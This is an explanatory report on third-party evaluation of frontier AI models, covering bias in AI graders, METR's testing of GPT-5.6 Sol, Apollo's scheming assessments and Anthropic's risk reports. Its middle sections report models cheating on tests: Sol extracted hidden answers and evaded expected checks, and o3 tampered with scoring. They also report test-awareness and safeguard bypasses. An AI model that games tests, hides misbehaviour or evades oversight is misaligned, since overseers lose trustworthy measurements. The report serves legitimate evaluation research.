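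Krell also thinks that Anthropic's comparison with bank supervision works against the company, because large banks get teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and a process developed over decades. Bank examiners can also legally demand records, and their agency can order a bank to change its practices. METR has access because Anthropic agreed to give it.

US bank examiners keep most of their findings confidential, but their regulator can still act on them, so confidentiality causes less trouble than it would at an AI company. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, so its main influence comes from publishing, and a redaction could remove much of the practical value of its report.

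## AI models that grade related models

An independent evaluator may have thousands of answers to score. If a test asks for a plan or an explanation, a program can't just compare the answer with a key, and experts are slow and expensive. The evaluator can instead have another language model grade the answers. This grader receives the question, the answer and usually a rubric listing what a good answer should contain, and it returns a score or a verdict of right or wrong. In another common design, it receives answers from two models and picks the better one.

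A nonprofit with no financial or personal ties to Anthropic might test a new Claude model's knowledge of biology using an older Claude model as the grader. If the grader scores Claude's answers too highly, the published result will be biased. Conflict-of-interest rules about shares, jobs and relatives would not cover this.

The harm from generous grading depends on the test. On a test of dangerous knowledge, generous grading makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which may lead to needless restrictions. If the grader is judging whether the model's answers are harmful, generous grading makes the model look safer than it is.

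### From self-preference to preference leakage

Researchers already knew that models tend to score their own text highly. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether this happens because models recognize their own writing. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarized 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. Each model then chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person, without being told who wrote which. The order of the summaries often changed the answer, so the researchers asked every question twice, once in each order. GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases and Llama 2 in 89%.

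GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all favored their own summaries, most strongly when the alternative was written by a person. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own writing, the models that became better at it also favored it more. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that recognition causes at least some of the bias.

The study had no human ratings of quality, so some of the favored summaries may have been better. But when two models compared the same pairs, the rates at which they preferred their own summaries added up to more than 100%, so on some pairs each model must have preferred its own, and they can't both have been right. The models are long out of date, and later studies have used better controls.

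Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Preference Leakage* that a grader can favor a model that learned from the grader's text, so stopping models from grading themselves is not enough. Such ties are common because developers often train models on text that other models wrote.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained one copy of Mistral 7B, a small model, and one copy of Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. The three teacher models then graded these "students" against each other in pairs on two benchmarks.

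The researchers measured how far a student's win rate from its own teacher exceeded the average of the win rates from both teachers in the pair. For example, if GPT-4o gave its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gave that student 40%, the average would be 50% and the excess would be 20% of it. The preference leakage score is the mean excess for the two students. These are the scores for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

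| Tie between the grader and the model that wrote the training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance: the writer had itself learned from the grader's text | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but a different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, GPT-4o graded a Mistral model trained on text from another Mistral model, which had itself been trained on GPT-4o's text. The extra step hardly reduced the bias. The scores also varied a lot between teachers. With GPT-4o and Llama as the pair, the main experiment found almost no leakage (−0.1% for the Mistral students and 1.7% for the Qwen students), so an evaluator could not correct a result by subtracting any of these figures.

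The graders did little or no better than guessing when Li and colleagues asked them to recognize their own students' answers. A simple text classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time, so the answers contained traces of the teachers. In a follow-up test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage also rose with the teacher's share of the training data, and there was no clear level below which it disappeared. Outside evaluators rarely know that share, because most developers don't disclose their training data.

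### Models that make the same mistakes

A grader can favor a model even when the two have no known tie. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models grade written answers by 39 models to difficult questions in 14 fields. The graders had no answer key. The researchers also gave the tested models a multiple-choice version of the questions to measure their actual accuracy.

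Qwen 2.5 72B, for instance, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen 2.5 7B as correct, but 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version, Llama got 51% right and Qwen 2.5 7B got 41%.

To find out whether such favoritism extended beyond families, Goel and colleagues developed a measure of similarity called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement):

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

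Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over all questions. For each question, the researchers multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. If they know only which option each model chose, they give that option a probability of 1, and observed agreement is then the share of questions on which the choices match.

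Chance agreement is how often the models would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. If *a* and *b* are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer, and every question has *n* options, then:

Chance agreement = *a* × *b* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*) / (*n* − 1)

Chance agreement is the probability that both models are right plus the probability that both are wrong and happen to choose the same one of the *n* − 1 wrong options. Subtracting it matters because two very accurate models agree on most questions even if they have nothing else in common. CAPA's denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so a score of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative score means less than chance.

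Suppose a grader and two models, A and B, each answer the same ten questions, with four options per question, and get six right. Model A gives the same four wrong answers as the grader, while Model B misses four questions that the grader gets right. The agreement expected by chance between the grader and either model is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 / 3, or about 0.41.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
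| Correct answers | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Observed agreement with the grader | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| CAPA | 1.0 | −0.36 |
| Score if the grader accepts only answers that match its own | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Real graders are less rigid than the one in this example, since a well-argued answer can change their verdict. But the example shows how a grader without an answer key can reward mistakes it shares with the model being graded, even if it cannot identify which model wrote the answers.

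Across the nine graders, the average correlation between the scores they gave and CAPA, which measures a model's similarity to the grader, was 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models deserve high scores and also tend to resemble good graders. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and remained statistically significant for every grader. They did not establish that similarity causes the higher scores. That would require making a model less similar to the grader without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

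Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this trend has continued, choosing a grader from another company gives less protection now than it did then.

### Telling favoritism from quality

A grader may give related models high scores because they are good. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can badly distort a measurement of the grader's bias. The study used four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Graders from each family compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, producing 9,312 verdicts. No model graded its own answers.

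When researchers held the answers fixed and changed the grader, Qwen and Yi favored their own families' answers by the same amount. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of comparisons when Qwen was the grader and an average of 54.4% with the other three graders, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. Yi's answers won 49.7% and 42.1%, also a difference of 7.6 points. The difference was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. The usual method, which compares a grader's support for its own family with its support for the others, makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look neutral because Qwen's answers were the strongest overall and Yi's the weakest.

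The family effect did not shrink when the researchers took human judgments of the answers into account, although their two human raters agreed on only about two-thirds of the items. Predictable text seems to explain part of the effect. Each token in a related model's answer was about twice as predictable to the grader as a token in other answers, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

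Newer models also favor their own family when grading, but this may not change how models rank. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as graders. They were slightly less likely to rate a response "unacceptable" if it came from their own family, but the comparison between models stayed much the same. The bias matters more for a decision based on a capability threshold than for a ranking, because a few extra points can move a model across the threshold without changing its rank.

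The size of the bias also depends on the grader. In tests with images, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found strong self-preference in Gemini 2.5 Pro and relatively little in GPT-4o. An evaluator should therefore measure its own grader's bias instead of assuming a typical figure.

Hiding the names of the models is easy but does little to stop AI graders from favoring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every grader ranked its own answer more favorably than outside graders ranked the same answer. This bias fell by about 8% when the graders were told which model wrote each answer. Removing the rubric did not weaken it. The results don't show whether graders also favor other models in their family, because the family figures included each grader's own answers.

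### Claude's rating of Claude's research

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined Slack messages and other work records, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement (AL0) to full autonomy (AL5). At AL4, or "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic used its own Claude models to rate how much of the work Claude had led.

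Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers this measurement of the company's research to the public and governments as they consider whether to slow AI development. The measurement is evidence of what the models can do, though it is not a formal capability evaluation.

There is no answer key for who led a piece of research. The records may also mislead any grader, because people don't write down all their thinking and may not mention routine work by AI. It is therefore hard to tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

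The increase is more convincing than the exact figure. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* put the share at less than 1% in February, and The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* put it at 1% in March. A rise of 25 points is much larger than the family effects in the studies above, although none of those studies tested this kind of rating.

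The 26% estimate depends heavily on where the grader draws the line between "leads" and the level below it, "collaborates". More than 90% of the work was at one of these two levels, so at least 64% was at "collaborates". If Claude had wrongly graded a tenth of the tasks that belonged at "collaborates" as "leads", the estimate would be about 7 points too high.

Business Today reported that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Anthropic also plans to have its embedded evaluators monitor these measurements. METR's November assessment provides a partial check. One of its conclusions was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to a summary by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish in a statement carried by ETV Bharat. That fits Anthropic's statement that none of the work has reached full autonomy, but it doesn't confirm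 the 26% figure.

A direct check would take fairly little effort. METR's staff at Anthropic could rate a random sample of 400 tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. The sampling error would be only about 4 points either way, though the raters might disagree about what "leads" means. Anthropic could also run another developer's open-weight model on the same records, which wouldn't require sending Anthropic's Slack messages to a competitor.

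### A kinship rule for graders

Securities law treats an auditor's spouse more strictly than a sister, and a rule for AI graders could likewise depend on how close the tie is:

- A model may not grade itself, another checkpoint of itself, or any model that it learned from or that learned from it.
- Another model from the same developer may grade only alongside an unrelated model, and the evaluator must publish both sets of scores.
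- Whichever graders the evaluator uses, human experts must mark a random sample of the answers without seeing the graders' scores.
- The report must name the exact version of each grader and describe any known ties to the tested model.

The nonprofit in the earlier example could still use the older Claude model under this rule, provided the new model had not learned from the older model's text. It would need to add a grader from another company and have a biologist mark the sample. To choose the outside grader, it could use CAPA: give several candidates and the tested model the same multiple-choice questions, then pick a capable candidate whose mistakes differ most from the tested model's.

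The main drawback is that an unrelated grader may be weaker. If it is worse at biology than the tested model, it may mark a correct but unfamiliar answer as wrong, and a dangerous model will look safe. In Goel and colleagues' study, similarity also had a greater effect on the scores from smaller graders. Replacing a strong related grader with a weak unrelated one could therefore make the result worse. Using both would help, because the experts could concentrate on the answers where the two graders disagree. They would still need the random sample to find mistakes that both graders make.

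It is also hard to tell which strong models are unrelated. Many are trained on overlapping data, and some on one another's text. Three graders from three companies may therefore provide far fewer than three independent judgments. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's makeup altered 18.5% of the outcomes, compared with a panel that gave each model family equal weight. Developers could help by telling evaluators, in confidence, which other models' text they used in training.

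An evaluator may also want to keep an unreleased model's answers about pathogens off a competing developer's servers, and that developer's safeguards might block the answers anyway. An open-weight grader run on the evaluator's own computers avoids both problems, though it may be less capable.

Where no suitable unrelated model exists, the evaluator could try to correct a related model's scores. Li and colleagues tested several corrections against human judgments. Changing the grader's instructions did not help, but adjusting its scores using a separate set of examples reduced their measure of biased errors from 17.8 to 7.3. These results are preliminary, and some bias remained. That bias could also affect the evaluation of a later, similar model if the developer reused the evidence, as the EU's Code allows.

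### Tests that a program can score

Whether the grading model is related to the model being tested matters much less when a program can check the result. For example, a program can check whether a model found the hidden text in a capture-the-flag exercise, or count the steps it completed in a simulated attack.

AI graders are safer on questions with definite answers, but they can still favor related models. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on questions such as mathematics problems. The questions in Goel and colleagues' study also had definite answers, but the graders favored similar models because they had no answer key. Evaluators should therefore supply the key whenever there is one. A detailed rubric is not a full substitute, since *The Judge Is Not Impartial* cites earlier work in which self-preference persisted even with fully objective rubrics.

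Evaluators can redesign some tests to need less judgment. They can run a model's code instead of asking a grader whether it looks correct, or ask for a specific quantity in a laboratory procedure instead of a full plan. But a model might know every quantity and still be unable to plan the work, or the reverse, so narrow questions can't replace all the open-ended ones.

Automatic scoring can also miss cheating, which inflated METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4. Finding it requires reading the records of each attempt. If an evaluator gives that job to a model, the kinship rule should apply to that model too.

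## The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before its release

Cheating was the main problem in METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in the summer of 2026. METR published its report on June 26, the day OpenAI opened the model to a small group of trusted partners. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company limited this preview at the US government's request. The general release followed on July 9. METR's report and the other outside tests show how much evidence a developer may have when it decides to deploy a model.

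### Access and approval

OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of Sol and a "railfree" version. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* explains that a railfree model has no system-level safeguards and has not learned to refuse requests. METR could also read the model's raw reasoning, and it received OpenAI's updated answers to a questionnaire about risk and a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. This access made refusals unlikely to hide what the model could do.

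METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. Both sides informally understood that the review was meant to protect confidential information, not to approve conclusions about risk. METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on nonpublic information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

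The version tested can also affect what an evaluator may publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes sample contract terms that treat each unreleased version or snapshot of a model as confidential. Under these terms, an evaluator who tested an early checkpoint that was never released would still need OpenAI's permission to publish the results after the model's launch.

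### How the time-horizon measure works

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a suite of more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which a program can score. For most of them, METR pays professionals to attempt the task and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

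Probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *b* describes how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is *h*, because the formula gives a 50% probability of success when *t* equals *h*. If *h* is 8 hours and *b* is 1, the model should succeed at 80% of two-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is 2 hours.

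The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, which is usually much less. The people METR timed knew little about each task beforehand, so an experienced employee may finish an eight-hour task in less than eight hours.

A tenfold increase on this scale does not always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

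### Three results from the same test

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its basic agent software. In one task it used its interim submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the results with them discarded and with them counted as successes.

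Suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task six times. It succeeds honestly once, cheats successfully three times and fails twice. The table shows how each treatment would change its score on this task, along with METR's actual estimates for Sol:

| Treatment of cheating | Score in the example | Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 1 of 6 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
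| Discard | 1 of 3 | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | 4 of 6 | Over 270 hours | None reported |

All three ways of handling cheating attempts can give misleading results. Counting them as failures can underestimate the model, because it might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes can overestimate it, because most real work has no hidden answer to find. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

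METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks. Even the 11.3-hour estimate depends on METR finding the cheating, because any cheating it missed would count as success. METR searches for cheating with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious attempts.

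### What METR concluded anyway

METR still judged that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. It also concluded that Sol did not reach "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's risk framework, for AI self-improvement. METR based these judgments on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

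The conclusion is plausible. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. But METR's judgment is weaker independent evidence than a successful measurement would have been, because the scores came from the developer and a trend cannot show whether a model departs from it.

METR's finding also doesn't settle whether Sol reached "High", the level below Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places Sol below High for self-improvement, based mainly on OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI had just revised those tests, partly because models were outgrowing the old ones. The system card reports that METR did not consider its measurement robust and links to METR's report, but it leaves out all three estimates, so someone who read only the card would not learn how far apart they were.

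### Apollo's assessment and the other outside tests

Apollo Research tested whether Sol would deceive people, sabotage work or secretly pursue its own goals. According to the system card, Apollo compared Sol with older OpenAI models (GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5) and some related pre-release checkpoints. Apollo found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than these models. Sol's accuracy did not fall when Apollo gave it a reason to answer questions incorrectly.

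In 16% of samples, Sol wrote that it might be in an alignment test, compared with 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. Sol may have detected the tests less often, or detected them without writing that it had. In one of Apollo's assessments of deliberate underperformance, Sol completely misidentified the purpose of the test in about 70% of samples. Its good behavior there is hard to interpret because it may have been responding to a different test from the one Apollo was running.

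METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and disclosed Sol's cheating and attempts to conceal misbehavior, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. That inference is fairly weak, since a company that catches obvious misbehavior may still miss subtle misbehavior. AISI found that Sol sometimes took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid checks it expected. METR itself warned that future models that misbehave less visibly might just have learned to evade detection.

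Other outside results varied with the test. In AISI's cyber evaluations, Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5, so its record-setting cheating at METR may partly reflect METR's tasks and instructions. The security testing company Irregular found Sol's hacking ability about equal to GPT-5.5's or slightly better. AISI saw a larger improvement, with Sol finishing "The Last Ones" in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 or 3 for GPT-5.5 (published counts differ). OpenAI would have had a different impression of Sol's progress if it had hired only one of these evaluators.

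### Dates and versions

These are the main public dates in 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 3 | Four private organizations start attacking Sol's safeguards |
| June 26 | The limited preview starts and METR publishes its report |
| July 9 | OpenAI releases Sol generally, with the full system card |
| August 6 | ChatGPT gets an updated Sol, while Codex and ChatGPT Work keep the July version |

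The private testers therefore had access 23 days before the preview and 36 days before the general release. METR's post does not give the date METR's access began. METR says a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, including setting up the model, repairing broken tasks and reviewing suspected cheating.

The publication date also doesn't show when the developer learned the results. Lucas Sato of METR disclosed that the organization had shared an interim report on GPT-5 with OpenAI on August 1, 2025, six days before that model's release. Evaluators could routinely publish the dates when they got access, first gave the developer their findings, and finished testing. Readers could then judge whether the findings arrived early enough to affect the release decision.

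METR described the version it tested as the final checkpoint. SecureBio had several checkpoints and reported results for one that was "stated to be the representative launch candidate", which suggests that SecureBio relied on OpenAI's word. The system card lists the models Apollo Research used for comparison but does not specify which checkpoint of Sol Apollo tested. Apollo's *Scheming research* reports tests of a "near-final" checkpoint of GPT-5.4, a "representative final" one of GPT-5.5 and an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.

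Testing a near-final checkpoint may be good enough, but an outsider can't tell whether it is from the label "near-final". The developer could give each checkpoint a permanent identifier and list any later training. Evaluators could also repeat a small sample of their tests on the public model. A large difference in the results would be a reason to investigate, though different safeguards could also cause one.

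Safeguards can change even faster than the model. AISI found ways around Sol's cyber safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the specific weaknesses before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. The details of AISI's results were therefore out of date by July 9, but its broader finding that skilled attackers could get past the safeguards probably still held.

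### What the August update inherited

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes two versions of Sol by month because both remained in use. OpenAI tested the August version's hacking ability on a near-final checkpoint and said it had added no new training meant to improve that ability before launch. Other training can improve hacking ability as a side effect, so this evidence is helpful but does not replace testing the final version.

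OpenAI did not rerun its self-improvement tests for the August version. It said that version had shown similar capabilities to the July version on several general tests, and that the July version was below High. The EU's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models relies on the same kind of comparison. OpenAI's reasoning may well be right, but METR had not been able to measure the July version reliably. The update therefore relied on OpenAI's own finding that Sol was below High, without a firm outside measurement to support it.

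### The dispute over o3

Testing time had already caused a dispute in April 2025, when OpenAI released its o3 model. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying it had tested o3 in "a relatively short time" with simple agent software, and that more effort would probably bring out higher performance. According to a later clarification, preserved in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, METR had not meant to suggest it had less time to test o3 than o1, OpenAI's previous major reasoning model.

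METR's work on o3 lasted 15 days, according to OpenAI's o3 system card (2025). That is close to the minimum METR now gives for a time-horizon evaluation, and less than the 20 business days in the EU's example. METR tested earlier checkpoints of o3, not the final one. It estimated a time horizon of about an hour and a half and found that o3 tried to cheat in roughly 1% of runs. In one task, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts.

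By 2026 METR had better access in at least one respect, because it had Sol's final checkpoint. The public record doesn't show whether it had more time. Measurement had become harder, because Sol cheated much more and could handle tasks near the limit of METR's suite. More time would help only if METR could close loopholes in the tasks and rerun them.

### Recent and inconclusive, or older and thorough?

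Although the evaluation of Sol was inconclusive, it was in some ways better than an older one because it tested the right model. METR originally put GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR (2026) raised that estimate by 55%, to roughly three and a half hours, when it changed its set of tasks. Even the bottom of Sol's range, with cheating counted as failure, was 5 hours. The evaluation therefore showed that METR's thorough report on GPT-5 from August 2025 no longer described OpenAI's best model. It also showed how much Sol cheated, which no evaluation of an older model could have done.

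A developer that wants to show a model is safe to deploy needs an upper limit on the model's abilities, and the test of Sol provided almost no such limit. When METR discarded the attempts in which Sol cheated, the top of the range was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

An older evaluation can put an upper limit on a new model's risk if a newer check shows that little has changed. METR used this approach for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. In its GPT-5 report, METR had concluded that small improvements on similar models were unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves and operating independently. It then found that the new model's time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes was in line with the trend, and that its design, training incentives and tools had not changed in ways critical to those risks. Together, these findings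 were better evidence than an inconclusive new test alone would have been.

That approach would not have worked for Sol, which was too far beyond GPT-5. Apollo was more cautious with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and declined to give any formal assessment. METR could similarly have reported its measurements and the cheating without drawing a conclusion about risk. Its judgment was still useful to readers who wanted an expert's best guess, and METR was open about what it based that judgment on.

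The July version of Sol stayed in use after its release, so a better evaluation would still have been worthwhile. METR could have closed the loopholes that Sol exploited and tested it again, which would also have provided a better baseline for later versions. By November, METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These could raise the 16-hour limit, but open-ended work is harder to score automatically, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

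## Repeated assessments and how long their results hold

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI was about to release it. But a developer's own staff use a model before its release, and it can cause harm then too. Anthropic's employees used Claude Mythos Preview widely for more than a month before outside partners got access. In a January 2025 post, METR argued that testing before public deployment is not an adequate way to manage AI risks.

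By late 2025, METR planned to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals and to combine the results into public assessments of the industry, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). METR's main concern was whether people could soon lose control of AI systems. That depends partly on what the best model can do, but also on how the company trains its models, what it lets them do internally and how well it monitors them. A company can change any of these without a release that would prompt an evaluation.

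### The first two rounds

The first round covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with an assessment window from February 16 to March 16, 2026. Each company shared its most capable internal models with METR, along with nonpublic information about how it used and monitored AI and how fast its models were improving. METR also ran its own tests, including eight open-ended tasks. METR published the joint report on May 19, after the companies approved the nonpublic information in it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called this approach much more promising than one-off assessments at release for studying misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. METR still tests individual models, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

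The companies received a draft of the joint report a week before publication but could not veto it. Until a company approved the use of its information, however, it could have left the project without public notice, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and withdrew. Such withdrawals would be a bigger problem in later rounds, because a company whose results were getting worse could drop out and make the industry's trend look better than it was.

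METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. These may have been reasonable compromises for a pilot. To tell whether a company improved between rounds, readers need its name and the same measurements each time.

The report appeared 64 days after the assessment window closed. Its most reassuring conclusion was that AI agents inside the companies could not sustain a large unauthorized operation against a determined response, but METR expected this conclusion to become substantially weaker in the coming months. Part of the period when it was most reliable had therefore passed before the public could read the report.

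METR lists a second exercise from August to October 2026. METR's report on its 11 weeks of work at Anthropic covers only that company, as The Indian Express noted in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR published the report on November 5, a week after the work ended. This was a much shorter delay than in the first round, but the second round didn't provide a new joint assessment of the four companies.

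### Anthropic's argument in February

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, the first in a series on the dangers of all its models, included a section on automated research. The section addressed the risk that a model could take over the work of scientists and make dangerous technology, including better AI, advance too fast for anyone to control. Anthropic argued that the risk of such a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model was very low. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, and that AI research would provide an early warning for other fields.

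Anthropic's models had outgrown most of its tests of autonomy, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with this survey:

- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, the survey would have produced the same reassuring result.
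- Five employees first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, which METR thought could push answers toward lower risk, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received.
- The survey's title and wording suggested that its purpose was to rule the danger out.

METR also disagreed with the argument itself. Ruling out full automation was not enough, because progress could still speed up dramatically if AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction of the research. METR recommended that Anthropic track measures that change earlier, such as the efficiency of its algorithms and its spending on different parts of research.

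### Two versions of one review

METR began the review on March 6, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14, and published on May 8. Anthropic did not use its right to veto publication and redacted nothing.

On April 27 METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review. The original assessed the Risk Report as written, and the updated version took into account corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. The most important correction was to a statement that none of the 16 employees believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, when one of them had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) recommended that readers use the original, which shows what an outside reviewer found before the developer made corrections. If METR had published only the updated version, the miscount would have been much easier to overlook.

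Both versions have the same main conclusion. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but said the evidence in the Risk Report did not establish this. Based on that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. Newer evidence persuaded it, including its own tests and the lack of any credible report, after months of use, that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field of science.

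The case for Opus 4.6 had grown stronger over time because the model stayed the same while experience with it accumulated. But the review was already out of date as a guide to Anthropic's best model when it was published, because it did not apply to the more capable Mythos Preview.

### What METR found in November

Anthropic repeated the exercise in August with a Risk Report on the models it had on July 15. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), remarked that a delay of this length would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. The report addressed a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, the point at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic said in August that it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that by the time they reach it, the company plans to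 have made them harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

METR spent 11 weeks checking this claim. According to the passages of its report that Mowshowitz reproduces, METR studied benchmark scores, efficiency measures and records of spending on AI agents, and conducted about 15 interviews. This work was far more extensive than a survey of 16 people, and it included the kinds of early measures that METR had asked for in May.

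METR estimated that the pace had doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks showed a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Employees reported that AI made them about 12 times as productive, but Infobae reported that METR considered this very weak evidence. People had put little effort into answering the informal polls, and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

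METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared the same day. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold at the time.

The threshold is hard to check exactly. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. On a simple reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, just short of doubling. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, it also defined the threshold against a different baseline, progress from 2018 to 2024, while METR used a later period. METR noted that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent speed-up look larger. It also noted that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify.

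Estimates of the speed-up also rose quickly. Anthropic's documents put it at 1.5 times or more for Opus 5.5 in September and later at 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate of 1.9 was higher partly because it included models Anthropic had not released. The confidence interval for METR's estimate includes all three figures, so the rise could be partly noise. But Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying pace had not changed. An evaluator who waited for each release would have had less evidence of the acceleration.

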